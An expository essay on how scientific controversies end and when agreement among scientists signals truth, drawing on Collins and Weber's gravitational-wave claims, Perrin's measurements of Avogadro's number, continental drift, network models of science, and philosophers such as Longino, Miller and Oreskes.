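Scientists sometimes settle disputes by means other than tests. In 1860 Pasteur, who denied that microbes arise spontaneously, opened 20 flasks of broth on an Alpine glacier, and mould grew in one. His rival Félix Pouchet did the same with eight flasks in the Pyrenees, and something grew in all of them. The French Academy of Sciences twice set up a committee to judge between them. Strevens reports that Pasteur's allies filled both committees and that Pouchet withdrew each time, which ended the dispute. The Academy reached the right conclusion but did not explain Pouchet's results, which were the strongest evidence against it. In the 1870s biologists discovered that some bacteria in hay form spores that survive boiling. Pouchet had used hay, so his flasks may have contained living spores before he opened them.

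Researchers can also mislead people while following the rule. Strevens cites findings that scientists with funding from soft-drink companies were five times more likely than others to find no link between sugary drinks and obesity. All of them presumably argued from data. The rule requires scientists to run tests, but it doesn't specify which tests to run or require them to publish disappointing results, so the available evidence can end up favoring one side.

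In *The Machine Stops*, a review of Strevens's book, the historian Henry Cowles (2021) asks whether science suffers because papers leave out what motivated the research. He suggests, but does not demonstrate, that the omission might contribute to problems such as results that other laboratories cannot reproduce. Still, a reader who suspects a laboratory of bias needs to know who paid for it, and a journal can print that information while still requiring scientists to argue from data rather than motives.

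### Collins and the experimenters' regress

The iron rule also assumes that scientists can tell whether somebody has carried out a test properly. The British sociologist Harry Collins has argued since 1975 that in a real controversy they often can't. He spent more than forty years among physicists who were looking for gravitational waves, the ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. An experiment takes skill that written instructions can't fully capture, so following them doesn't guarantee that it works. Scientists normally know that it has worked because it gives the right result. When they disagree about what the right result is, they need a good detector to find out, but they can't tell whether a detector is good without already knowing the right result. Collins calls this circularity the *experimenters' regress*.

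His main example is Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland, who built the first gravitational-wave detectors, large aluminium bars that should vibrate very slightly when a wave passes. Weber looked for vibrations that occurred at the same moment in two distant bars, since a passing lorry would shake only one. In 1969 he announced that he had found them, at about a thousand times the rate physicists expected. Six other experiments found nothing. The critics could say that Weber was seeing noise, while he could blame their detectors or methods.

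By about 1975 nearly every physicist in the field had rejected Weber's claim. In a summary of his 1981 paper on how the dispute ended, Collins says that each negative result could mean either that there were no waves or that the experimenter lacked skill. The physicist Richard Garwin then published the first flat denial, which seemed to encourage others to be equally blunt.

Allan Franklin, an American physicist and philosopher, thinks that the critics had better evidence. They had checked their instruments by *calibration*, which means testing a device on a signal of known size. Nautilus' *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos* describes how they sent pulses of known energy into their own bars and detected them. Neither they nor Weber could detect the pulses using Weber's preferred method of analysis. The critics also exchanged data and computer programs, and ran Weber's method on their own data without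 finding his effect. One German experiment used a design as close to his as possible.

Collins replied that calibration need not end the regress, because someone can deny that an artificial pulse behaves like a gravitational wave. Weber eventually suggested that real waves produced longer pulses than his critics expected. Franklin concedes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* that this case is not at all typical of physics. When chemists test a new spectrometer on hydrogen, whose spectrum they know well, nobody doubts that hydrogen is a fair test. Perovic (2017) argues in *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider* that the regress doesn't follow even for the collider, where calibration and measurement are hard to separate.

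Some of the evidence against Weber didn't depend on what gravitational waves are like. A programming error had created false coincidences between his two detectors. He also reported coincidences between recordings that turned out to have been made four hours apart. A method that finds simultaneous events in recordings made at different times will find them whether or not there are any waves. Collins's regress shows that a determined person can always hold out, and Weber defended his results until he died in 2000. Collins denies that the critics were irrational or that scientists can never repeat an experiment.

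### Explaining true and false beliefs alike

Collins's work belongs to a tradition that David Bloor helped found. In *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976), Bloor set out a *symmetry principle*, under which the same types of cause should explain both true and false beliefs. People often explain errors by ambition or prejudice and correct beliefs by the evidence. Bloor thought that a historian who did this would stop looking for causes as soon as a belief turned out to be true.

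The principle is useful in the Weber case because physicists in 1975 could not look up the answer, so the fact that his claim was false doesn't explain how they came to reject it. It also gives historians a reason to ask about Eddington's hopes, even though he was right, and about the good reasons Weber had for his mistaken claim.

Collins adopted a strict version of the principle in 1981. In *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, Collins (2018) says that a sociologist should never explain a belief by its truth, because such explanations make it too easy to stop investigating. He calls this rule for doing sociology *methodological relativism*, and he accepts that nobody knows whether nature forces scientists' conclusions in the long run.

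But the facts can be among the causes of a belief. To explain why a working thermometer reads 20 degrees, we have to mention that the room is at 20 degrees, and to explain a wrong reading, we have to mention the fault as well. Both explanations are causal, so they satisfy Bloor's principle if it only requires that true and false beliefs both be explained by causes. If it forbids mentioning the temperature, it rules out the most important part of the explanation.

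Bloor could answer that Weber and his critics both knew the other detectors had found no signal, so this cannot explain why they disagreed. He would be right, and their disagreement needs another explanation, such as Weber's trust in his own method. But the lack of a signal helps explain why six experiments agreed with one another. If their bars had vibrated together as Weber's seemed to, many of these physicists would probably have supported him. A sociologist who leaves out the lack of a signal cannot say whether the physicists' agreement depended on the facts.

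### What the 2015 detection settled

On 14 September 2015 the two detectors of LIGO, an American observatory, picked up a gravitational wave. Each detector has two arms four kilometres long and uses lasers to detect changes in their length as small as one ten-thousandth of a proton's diameter. The same signal reached the detectors, in Louisiana and Washington State, within a hundredth of a second of each other, and it had the shape physicists had calculated for two black holes merging. Collins writes that he first suspected a false alarm but had decided by that Thursday that it was the "real thing".

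Weber and his critics both expected gravitational waves to exist, but they disagreed about whether he had detected any. LIGO's detection shows that the waves exist, but the ones it found were far too weak to show up in Weber's aluminium bars. The detection doesn't prove that the critics reasoned well in 1975, since people can reach a correct verdict for bad reasons. The case for their reasoning still rests on the pulses and the errors in Weber's analysis.

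Collins thinks LIGO changed what physicists take for granted. They can now judge a new detector by whether it finds the waves they expect, which they could not do in Weber's day. He still wants a social explanation of why almost nobody doubts LIGO's detection after so many others had failed. LIGO's preparation for doubts is surely part of the answer. In earlier runs, a few people had secretly inserted fake signals to see whether the team would find them and interpret them correctly. Collins studied two of these exercises and found that the scientists still had to agree on assumptions that no calculation could prove.

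Other kinds of instruments provided a stronger check in August 2017. LIGO and the European detector Virgo registered a gravitational wave from two merging neutron stars, and 1.7 seconds later NASA's Fermi satellite recorded a burst of gamma rays. Within hours, telescopes found a new point of light in the part of the sky that the wave detectors had indicated. The satellite and telescopes shared no equipment with LIGO, so if LIGO had been detecting its own noise, the match would have to be a coincidence.

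### Perrin and the number of molecules

*Convergence of evidence* is support for one conclusion from several lines of evidence that do not share the same sources of error. The philosopher Ian Hacking gave the example of a pattern of dark dots that biologists see in certain cells with light, fluorescence and electron microscopes. These microscopes work by different physical processes, so it would be "a preposterous coincidence" if they all produced the same false pattern (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Experiment in Physics*, 1998).

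The most famous case is the French physicist Jean Perrin's argument for atoms. In 1900 some leading scientists, including the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald and the physicist Ernst Mach, still regarded atoms as a convenient fiction, much as Bellarmine had regarded the moving Earth. If atoms and molecules are real, 18 grams of water must contain a definite number of molecules, and the corresponding amount (a *mole*) of any other substance must contain the same number. This is *Avogadro's number*, N.

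Perrin's best-known method used tiny grains of gamboge, a tree resin, floating in water. Air thins out with altitude because gravity pulls molecules down while their motion spreads them out. Perrin reasoned that the grains should thin out in the same way, only over a fraction of a millimetre because they are so much heavier than molecules. If there are n₀ grains at one level and n at a height h above it, then

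N = (RT / wh) × ln(n₀/n)

where w is the weight of one grain in water, T is the absolute temperature, and R is a constant that chemists had measured from gases. In one series the grains had a radius of about 0.0002 mm, and for every 100 at the bottom there were 12 at a height of 0.09 mm. With w ≈ 7.8 × 10⁻¹⁷ newtons and RT ≈ 2,440 joules, the formula gives N ≈ 7 × 10²³.

In *Les Atomes* (1913) Perrin listed thirteen determinations of N, some his own and some by other scientists. Eight of them show how varied they were:

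| Quantity measured | N (× 10²³) |
|---|---|
| How grains thin out with height | 6.8 |
| How far grains drift in a given time | 6.9 |
| How fast grains rotate | 6.5 |
| Viscosity of gases | 6.2 |
| Brightness of the blue sky | 6.0 |
| Cloudiness of a fluid near its critical point | 7.5 |
| Spectrum of light from a hot body | 6.4 |
| Helium given off by radium | 6.4 |

All thirteen lay between 6.0 and 7.5 × 10²³. The modern value is 6.022 × 10²³.

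The argument isn't circular, even though every one of these calculations assumed that molecules exist, because the assumption only ensures that each method produces a number. If there were no molecules, there would be no reason to expect the numbers calculated from the brightness of the sky and the amount of helium from radium to match.

Suppose that without atoms each method could have given any result across a range of ten powers of ten, with each power equally likely. The chance that a second result would fall within about 25% of the first is roughly 2%. The chance that twelve further results would all fall that close to the first is around 4 in 10²¹. This figure is far too small, because it treats all thirteen methods as independent.

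The measurements of height, drift and rotation were not independent, because they all assumed that a grain has the same average energy of motion as a molecule. If that were false, all three would be wrong together. Their values for N were all 8% to 15% too high, which suggests that they shared some smaller error too. They also relied on similar measurements of the grains' size, but comparing the methods provides a check on that. N depends on the cube of the radius in the height method but only on the radius itself in the drift method. If Perrin had overestimated the radius by 10%, the height result would have been 25% too low and the drift result only 9% too low. The two results differed by about 1%.

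The radium method used neither the grains nor the assumption about their energy. Physicists counted the particles radium emits, one at a time, and measured the volume of helium they turned into. The sky method relied on how gas scatters sunlight. Perrin chose which results to include, and scientists who know the expected answer may stop looking for errors once they reach it. But even if only three of the thirteen methods were independent, the chance of such agreement without atoms would be about 1 in 2,500. That agreement would raise a doubter's probability that atoms exist from 1% to about 96%.

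The philosopher Bas van Fraassen has objected that Perrin set out to give physicists a way to measure a quantity in their theory, not to prove that invisible things exist. On his reading, physicists needed that measurement whether or not they believed in atoms. This may be a fair account of Perrin's aims, but it doesn't explain why the measurements agree. Ostwald had opposed atoms for years, but by 1909 he had announced that he accepted them, citing the experiments on moving grains and others on electrically charged gases.

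When independent methods disagree, scientists can also use the difference to find a faulty assumption. The American physicist Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron by watching charged oil drops in air, and his value implied that Avogadro's number, N, was 6.06 × 10²³. Around 1930 physicists obtained 6.02 × 10²³ by using X-rays to measure the spacing of atoms in crystals. The difference was less than 1%, but larger than either method's stated error. Physicists eventually traced most of it to the figure Millikan had used for the viscosity of air.

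## How criticism and controversy lead to agreement

Other physicists found the error in Millikan's figure for the viscosity of air. Scientists often want their own work to be right, so they are better at finding fault with a rival's. By criticizing each other's work, a group of biased people might reach more accurate conclusions than its members would alone.

Suppose an argument contains an error that its author will never look for, and each of five critics has a 40% chance of finding it. If they search independently, the chance that all five miss it is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. But if all five accept the assumption that hides the error, none of them will find it, and adding more critics like them won't help.

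### Hearing the other side

The British philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people should hear even opinions they are sure are false. Such an opinion may be true or partly true. Even if it is completely false, people who never have to answer it forget the reasons for their own view and hold it as a prejudice. Mill thought that people could not have been so confident in Newton's physics if questioning it had been illegal.

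Mill wanted people to hear objections from those who believe them, because a teacher who summarises an opponent's case tends to weaken it. He thought that calmer bystanders learn from debate, though he did not expect opponents to persuade each other and admitted that debate often makes partisans more extreme. Proposals for debates between AI systems rest on the same hope that bystanders will learn. Similarly, in the dispute over gravitational waves, Weber never conceded, but nearly everyone else in the field made up their minds.

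In 1942 the American sociologist Robert Merton described criticism as a duty that scientific institutions impose on their members. Under this norm, which he called *organised scepticism*, scientists should suspend judgment until they have examined the evidence, and no belief is too sacred to examine. Merton saw no sign that scientists are more honest than other people. He thought fraud was rare in science because colleagues and rivals check each other's work closely.

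Individual scientists often fall short of this ideal. In the early 1970s Ian Mitroff interviewed 42 scientists who studied the Moon rocks from the Apollo missions. They rated the colleagues they saw as most attached to their own theories among the most outstanding. Science depends on scientists criticizing each other's work, but they compete for credit, which goes to whoever publishes a discovery first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this encourages them to share results quickly but discourages them from repeating other people's experiments.

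### Longino's four conditions

The American philosopher Helen Longino, in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science*, asks what a community needs for criticism to correct its members' biases. Like Duhem, she holds that data support a hypothesis only together with background assumptions. For example, an anthropologist who assumes that men's hunting drove human evolution may see a chipped stone as a weapon, while one who assumes that women's gathering drove it may see the same stone as a tool for preparing plants. Longino lists four conditions under which critics can expose such assumptions.

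The community needs public venues for criticism, such as journals and conferences. Without them, a good objection or idea may reach only a few people. In 1963 the Canadian geophysicist Lawrence Morley sent two journals an explanation of magnetic patterns on the sea floor. Both rejected it, and one referee reportedly thought it more suitable for a cocktail party. The explanation later helped to establish continental drift.

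The community also has to change its beliefs over time in response to criticism. In 1847 the Hungarian physician Ignaz Semmelweis made doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in chlorinated lime. The share of mothers who died fell from 18% in April to about 2% in June. Colleagues published the result, but most obstetricians ignored or rejected it for years. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2023) opens with this case and models researchers who prefer to act as their neighbours do. In the model, such communities can split permanently in belief and practice. Pressure to conform generally makes an accurate consensus less likely, because a doctor who believes in hand-washing but doesn't do it produces no evidence for anyone else.

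Critics and the people they criticise must share some public standards, or neither side has to treat the other's objections as relevant. Longino doubts that any fixed list of standards would suit every context. She compares the historian Thomas Kuhn's list (accuracy, consistency, simplicity, breadth of scope and fruitfulness) with standards she finds in feminist work on science, which favour new theories over ones that fit accepted ideas, and theories with many kinds of causes over those with few. Only accuracy, meaning agreement with observation, is on both lists. This is a point in favour of Strevens's iron rule, because people who disagree about the other standards can still argue about whether a prediction came true.

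The last condition is equality of intellectual authority, which Longino later called "tempered" equality. It rules out agreement that comes from political or economic power or from excluding dissenters, but it allows people's views to carry different weight depending on their training and past record. In August 1948 the Soviet agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, announced that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved his views. Several geneticists recanted within days, and many lost their posts. Soviet biologists then largely agreed in public, but they would have done so whether or not Lysenko was right about genes.

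Freedman (2009) objects in *Diversity and the Fate of Objectivity* that this kind of objectivity amounts to agreement on standards that depend on context, and that Longino's reason for wanting diverse scientists is therefore political. A community could meet all four conditions and still be wrong, for instance if nobody has thought of the right hypothesis. But the conditions make some errors easier to find. People who don't share an assumption are more likely to notice it, and if accuracy is one of the shared standards, they can use observations to show that the assumption is false.

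### When sharing results backfires

Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* shows how science can go wrong when scientists share every result with everyone as soon as possible. In his example, four medical researchers put the probability that a new treatment is better than the old one at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. As in O'Connor and Weatherall's model of distrust, only the two who favour the new treatment test it.

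The new treatment is better, but by bad luck both tests come out slightly against it. Each such result has a probability of 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse, so the chance of getting two is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. Each result has a likelihood ratio of 2/3, so when all four researchers hear both, their odds that the treatment is better fall to 4/9 of what they were, and their probabilities fall to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. Nobody now thinks the new treatment is worth trying, so nobody will discover the mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her probability would have been about 0.56, and she would have run another test.

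Zollman then simulated larger groups in three arrangements. In a ring, each researcher sees only the results of two neighbours. A wheel adds one person who exchanges results with everybody. In a complete network, everyone sees everyone's results. The old treatment works 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. Each researcher treats 1,000 patients per round, and a run ends when everyone has abandoned the new treatment or everyone is more than 99.99% sure that it is better.

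The complete network was the fastest arrangement but the least accurate, and the ring was the most accurate. With ten researchers, the complete network settled on the better treatment in about 89% of runs and the ring in about 97%. Zollman also tested every possible network of up to six people, and those with fewer connections were again slower and more accurate. When only one researcher in a group of six was still using the new treatment, a complete network was almost three times as likely as the most accurate network to abandon it in the next round.

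This effect is limited to hard problems. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulations with a wider range of settings. With ten researchers and 1,000 patients each, the ring's advantage shrank to less than two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%. Larger groups also gained less from the ring. With 100 researchers and the original 50.1% treatment, the complete network was right in 99.12% of runs and the ring in all of them, but the complete network took 20 rounds on average, compared with 1,977 for the ring.

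So withholding results helps only when the two methods are nearly equal and data are scarce. Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues suggest better solutions. Some researchers could keep testing both methods, or the community could demand more data before abandoning one. They also point to a related model in which some members only want to sway the others, and better-connected communities do better.

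Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, agrees that the benefit depends on how hard the problem is. He cites several laboratory experiments in which groups searching for the best solution sometimes did better when their members had less information about one another, because they tried a wider range of options. He also warns that many ways of keeping opinions diverse delay consensus, and that some can split a community into hostile camps. The model therefore supports funding a few people to work on an unpopular idea more than it supports keeping scientists ignorant of each other's results.

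### How controversies end

Scientists sometimes stop arguing without finding out who was right. An outsider deciding whether to believe the accepted claim can ask whether the argument would have ended the same way if that claim were false.

If a controversy ends because of evidence, it would probably have ended differently had the facts been different. Either one side made a risky prediction that came true, or the other side could no longer reasonably explain away the evidence, and neither is likely when the winning side is wrong.

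Other controversies end by negotiation. In August 2006, astronomers meeting in Prague voted for a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto. A vote is a sensible way to settle a dispute about the meaning of a word, but the public learned nothing new about Pluto from it. When a committee negotiates a statement about the facts, outsiders learn what every member was willing to sign. That is some evidence that the statement is true, but a vague compromise may hide a real disagreement.

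An authority can also declare a winner, as the Communist Party did for Lysenko. The French Academy's ruling against Pouchet gave outsiders little reason to think he was wrong. The judges were Pasteur's allies and would probably have ruled the same way even if Pouchet had been right, so outsiders have to look at the experiments instead.

Finally, a controversy may end because people lose interest. From 1910 into the 1940s, the Austrian physicist Felix Ehrenhaft reported electric charges smaller than Millikan's charge for the electron. By the 1940s most physicists had stopped replying, though nobody had fully explained his measurements. There is reason to believe Millikan because other methods, such as X-ray measurements, gave nearly the same charge, not because physicists stopped replying to Ehrenhaft.

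### Continental drift

The dispute over continental drift ended mainly because of evidence found after Wegener proposed the idea in 1912. At the time, his critics could explain matching fossils on different continents by land bridges that had since sunk. They also showed that the forces he suggested, from the Earth's rotation and the tides, were far too weak to move continents. Wegener estimated that Greenland was moving away from Europe by several metres a year, hundreds of times the actual rate. By Kuhn's standards, Wegener's theory had the broader scope, but his critics' position was more consistent with accepted physics.

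A few geologists kept working on continental drift, including Alexander du Toit in South Africa, who documented close matches between rocks there and in South America. In the 1950s physicists in Britain found new evidence in the magnetism of rocks. Many rocks preserve the direction of the Earth's magnetic field from when they formed, which shows where the magnetic pole seemed to be at the time. Rocks from Europe and North America gave two different paths for the pole, about 30 degrees of longitude apart. The paths roughly coincide if the continents are moved together to close the Atlantic. But doubters could still reply that old rocks might not have kept their original magnetism.

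The sea floor provided evidence that was much harder to dismiss. In the early 1960s the American geologist Harry Hess proposed that new crust forms at the ridges that run through the oceans and spreads outwards on both sides. Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews in Cambridge, and Morley independently, realised that a spreading sea floor should carry magnetic stripes symmetrical about the ridge, because the Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time and lava records its direction as it cools. The widths of the stripes should correspond to the times between reversals, which other researchers were dating from lava on land. If the floor moves 4.5 centimetres a year on each side, rock from a reversal 700,000 years ago should lie 0.045 m × 700,000, or about 32 kilometres, from the ridge.

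In 1965 James Heirtzler argued against Vine and Matthews's explanation. A year later, he and Walter Pitman published magnetic measurements taken aboard the research ship *Eltanin* across a ridge in the South Pacific. The magnetic pattern on one side of the ridge was almost a mirror image of the other, and it matched the dated reversals of Earth's magnetic field if the seafloor had spread at a nearly steady 4.5 centimetres a year. Researchers also found the same sequence of reversals in columns of mud from the seabed.

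Earthquakes provided a test because the two views predicted that faults along ocean ridges would slip in opposite directions. Ocean ridges consist of segments that are offset sideways and joined by faults. If the segments were once a single line, later torn apart, the two sides of each fault should slip in the direction that increases the offset. The Canadian geophysicist J. Tuzo Wilson pointed out in 1965 that if new seafloor spreads from both segments, the rock between them should slip the other way. In 1967 Lynn Sykes reported on ten earthquakes along such faults, and in all ten the fault had slipped as Wilson predicted.

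By about 1968 most specialists accepted that continents move, though they still disagreed about what drives them. Most of the change in opinion took only a few years, too fast to be explained by sceptics retiring. Some people held out, including Harold Jeffreys, the Cambridge mathematician who had calculated that the crust was too rigid for continents to move. Outsiders still had good reason to believe the majority, because dated lavas, seabed mud, magnetic surveys and earthquake records share few sources of error, and some of the people who collected the evidence had expected it to show the opposite.

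### Two theories of consciousness

Geologists came across many of their decisive tests while working on other things, but consciousness researchers recently tried to arrange one on purpose. One count in 2024 found more than 200 theories of consciousness, according to PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown*. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) report in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* that the support a theory receives often depends on the methods researchers choose.

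Their study, published in *Nature*, was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which supporters of rival theories and neutral researchers design an experiment together. They agree in advance on what each theory predicts and which results would count against it. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) set out the plan two years before the *Nature* paper.

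*Integrated information theory* identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself as a unified whole. Its supporters think the relevant network is probably at the back of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. According to *global neuronal workspace theory*, a person becomes conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, with the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, playing a central part.

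The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds and watched for particular targets. The researchers measured brain activity with magnetic resonance imaging in 120 people, with magnetic sensors outside the head in 102, and with electrodes inside the skull in 34. Neutral teams collected and analysed all the data, and at least two laboratories used each method. They used a third of the sample to refine the analysis and kept the rest for the final test.

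| Question | Integrated information | Global workspace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity reveal what a person sees? | Best at the back; adding prefrontal activity doesn't help | Also in the prefrontal cortex | Faces and objects could be told apart with over 95% accuracy at the back and about 70% in the prefrontal cortex, which mostly did not reveal which way a face was turned |
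| What happens while an image stays in view? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the image | Brief prefrontal bursts when the image appears and disappears | Some activity at the back lasted as long as the image; there was generally no prefrontal burst when it disappeared |
| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, throughout | Visual areas with the prefrontal cortex | No lasting synchrony at the back; some between frontal and early visual areas |

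Each theory made some correct predictions but failed on others that were important to it. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* argues that poor sensitivity can't explain the missing prefrontal burst, because the same sites responded strongly when the image appeared. Supporters of integrated information theory attributed the missing synchrony partly to electrode placement, since only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. Supporters of the workspace theory also published their own interpretation, and the consortium did not declare a winner.

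The dispute had already become bitter by September 2023. A few months after the team presented its first results, 124 researchers signed an open letter that month calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. They complained that news coverage had presented the theory as a leading, well-tested one when the experiment hadn't tested its central claims. The first results had also helped settle a 1998 bet, which Nautilus' *Inside the big bet on consciousness* recounts. The neuroscientist Christof Koch had bet the philosopher David Chalmers that researchers would find a clear sign of consciousness in the brain within 25 years, and Koch conceded.

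The letter's complaint about the experiment has some merit. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that they tested where each theory locates consciousness in the brain, not its mathematical core, so supporters could give up the location and keep the core, as Duhem would have expected. The agreement made in advance still helped, because neither side could deny having made the predictions that failed. The complaint about electrodes also suggests what to try next. In *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) plan tests of both theories in monkeys and mice, where researchers can record from the brain more densely. Prominent supporters of each theory helped write the protocol.

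### When dissent does not help

Mill and Longino both want communities to listen to dissenters, but some dissenters repeat objections that others have already answered, and some don't believe what they say. Levisohn (2001), in *Inclusion and Objectivity*, begins a discussion of Longino with the example of Thabo Mbeki, who publicly doubted that HIV causes AIDS while he was president of South Africa. His doubts brought new attention to a small group of scientists who denied the link. Researchers at Harvard estimated in 2008 that his government's delays in providing treatment had caused more than 330,000 deaths.

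The best-known of these scientists, the American virologist Peter Duesberg, argued that drugs caused AIDS and that people with haemophilia fell ill from the blood products they received. The claim about blood products could be tested, and in 1995 Sarah Darby and colleagues compared British patients with severe haemophilia, all of whom needed these products. Among those without HIV, about 8 in 1,000 died each year, the same rate as before the epidemic. Among those with HIV, the rate had reached 81 in 1,000 by the early 1990s. Duesberg continued to deny that HIV caused AIDS.

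It is more useful to judge dissenters by how they respond when someone answers them than by their motives. Motives are hard to prove, and a company that pays people to create doubt may still raise a valid objection. Longino's second condition can apply to dissenters as well as to the majority. Wegener revised his book three times and added new evidence in response to his critics, whereas Duesberg kept his conclusion after the comparison had gone against it.

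The philosophers Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner proposed a stricter test in 2015. They consider dissent harmful to inquiry if it meets all four of these conditions: wrongly rejecting the accepted claim would have severe consequences, the dissenting research breaks established standards, the research protects producers from risk at the public's expense, and the risks to producers and the public fall largely on different people. The test would not have counted Wegener's dissent as harmful, because nobody's safety depended on whether continents move.

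In *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018), Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann argue that no such test reliably separates harmful dissent from useful dissent. Dissenters often dispute the very standards they are accused of breaking, and a majority that can label its critics harmful will sometimes silence useful ones. This is a strong argument against using a test to decide who may speak, but a weaker one against using a test to decide whose objections deserve another reply, because researchers have limited time and must choose which objections to answer. Someone who fails the test can still publish, and can regain attention with a new observation.

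Dissenters can also say in advance what would change their minds. In 2010 the American physicist Richard Muller, who doubted the quality of the temperature records, started a project to reanalyse them, partly funded by a foundation run by the oil billionaire Charles Koch. In March 2011 Anthony Watts, a blogger who thought that badly placed weather stations had exaggerated the warming, promised to accept whatever the project found. That October it reported about as much warming as earlier studies had, and Muller accepted the result. Watts rejected it, objecting that the analysis covered too long a period and had not yet been peer reviewed, though he had mentioned neither condition in March.

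## When agreement among scientists is a sign of truth

Few people can reanalyse two centuries of temperature records, as Muller did. Most have to rely on people who have studied the question, and often know only that those people agree. The British philosopher Peter Vickers told Coda Story that nobody would hand a textbook on vaccines to someone worried about getting vaccinated, because that person may not have the background to judge it. But scientists also agree for reasons that have nothing to do with the truth, so an outsider needs a way to tell the two kinds of agreement apart.

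### Explaining an agreement

In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, the philosopher Boaz Miller argues that an outsider may conclude that scientists know something if their knowing it best explains why they agree. Someone who hears squeaks in the kitchen and finds chewed cheese and a small hole under the cupboard concludes in the same way that there is a mouse. Agreement among scientists has three rival explanations. The scientists may have been lucky, like someone who reads the right time off a stopped watch. Something may be misleading all of them, such as a shared prejudice. Or they may have agreed on purpose, to serve some aim other than knowledge.

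When the US National Academy of Sciences published a report on the biological effects of radiation in 1956, American geneticists concealed that they disagreed considerably about which doses were safe. They feared that physicists would otherwise claim the subject for themselves, and they thought the public could not cope with uncertainty. They would probably have appeared to agree whatever the facts about radiation were.

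Miller argues that these rival explanations become unlikely when a consensus meets three conditions, each a matter of degree. The first is that the parties share basic terms, methods and rules of evidence. At the 1994 United Nations conference on population in Cairo, delegates agreed on a document about "family planning" and "women's empowerment" but left each country free to interpret those terms, so they agreed more on a text than on any claim. Parties can meet this condition and still disagree about some things. Physicists dispute what quantum mechanics implies about reality, but they all use the same equations, so outsiders can rely on the predictions and leave the interpretation open.

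The evidence must also appear to converge, meaning that several kinds of evidence support the claim and nobody is ignoring evidence against it. Miller asks only for apparent convergence because scientists have no agreed method for combining different kinds of evidence, and careful reviewers can reach different conclusions from the same studies.

Research on stomach ulcers did not meet this condition. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, most doctors blamed excess acid. An influential American study in 1954 had found no bacteria in more than a thousand stomach samples, but the stain it used shows the relevant bacterium poorly. Supporters of the bacterial theory had lower status, and physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to survive. Drug companies had little reason to support the theory, since it implied that one course of antibiotics could replace years of antacids.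 In 1984 the Australian doctor Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacterium and cured himself with antibiotics. He and his colleague Robin Warren won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

Miller uses this case against the philosopher Aviezer Tucker, who had argued that knowledge is the best explanation for uncoerced agreement in a large and varied group. Tucker thought that many different biases would rarely all favour the same conclusion. In the ulcer case, professional status, accepted physiology and commercial interest had little to do with one another, yet all favoured the acid explanation.

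The third condition is social diversity. Miller imagines a consensus that passive smoking doesn't cause lung cancer, supported by several kinds of studies. If tobacco companies turned out to have paid for all the studies, the agreement would no longer be convincing, however well the evidence seemed to fit together.

In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on passive smoking. Of the 31 by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. A reader who saw only the first group would have found 94% agreement on a false claim.

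The philosopher Jacob Stegenga thinks that diversity matters only because it tends to bring in more evidence, and more kinds of it, and that stricter methods of assessing evidence could do the same job. He may be right about what scientists need. But outsiders can find out who paid for a study much more easily than they can tell whether its authors analysed the data properly, so diversity still helps them judge whether agreement is a sign of truth.

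### Whether scientists should aim to agree

The American historian Naomi Oreskes, in *Why Should We Trust Science?*, gives outsiders two reasons to rely on scientists. The first is that scientists study the world for a living, much as plumbers deal with pipes, and their predictions and treatments have a good record. The second is that they check one another's work. Editors send papers to critical reviewers, universities examine a scholar's work before granting a permanent post, and other researchers test published claims by trying to build on them. These practices make it harder for one person's biases to decide the outcome.

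Jacob Ossar, who reviewed Oreskes's book, explains that she treats trust as a matter of degree. The less open and diverse a scientific community is, the less anyone should trust its consensus. Oreskes also argues that past failures gave warning signs at the time. She says there was no scientific consensus on eugenics, the programme of improving humanity by selective breeding, although critics of science often cite it as a consensus that was badly wrong. The anthropologist Franz Boas and the geneticists J. B. S. Haldane and Hermann Muller, among others, criticised it. Muller's socialism made him quick to notice that social conditions could account for differences that eugenicists attributed to genes.

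Ossar worries mainly that outsiders have to identify experts by their posts, prizes and publications, all of which come from other experts. Oreskes answers that anyone can tell Princeton University from a think tank with a political agenda, but many people have been fooled by fraudulent online colleges. Her point about track records is a better answer, because an outsider can see without a scientist's help that an eclipse came on the predicted day.

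The American philosopher Miriam Solomon denies that consensus is a goal of science. Miller summarises her argument in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*. Scientists favour a theory partly because of its successes, such as correct predictions, and partly because of influences such as pride, ideology or a taste for simplicity. Solomon thinks a community should spread the first kind of influence across theories in proportion to their success. If two theories each explain something the other can't, both should have supporters. Everyone should agree only when one theory has all the successes, which is rare.

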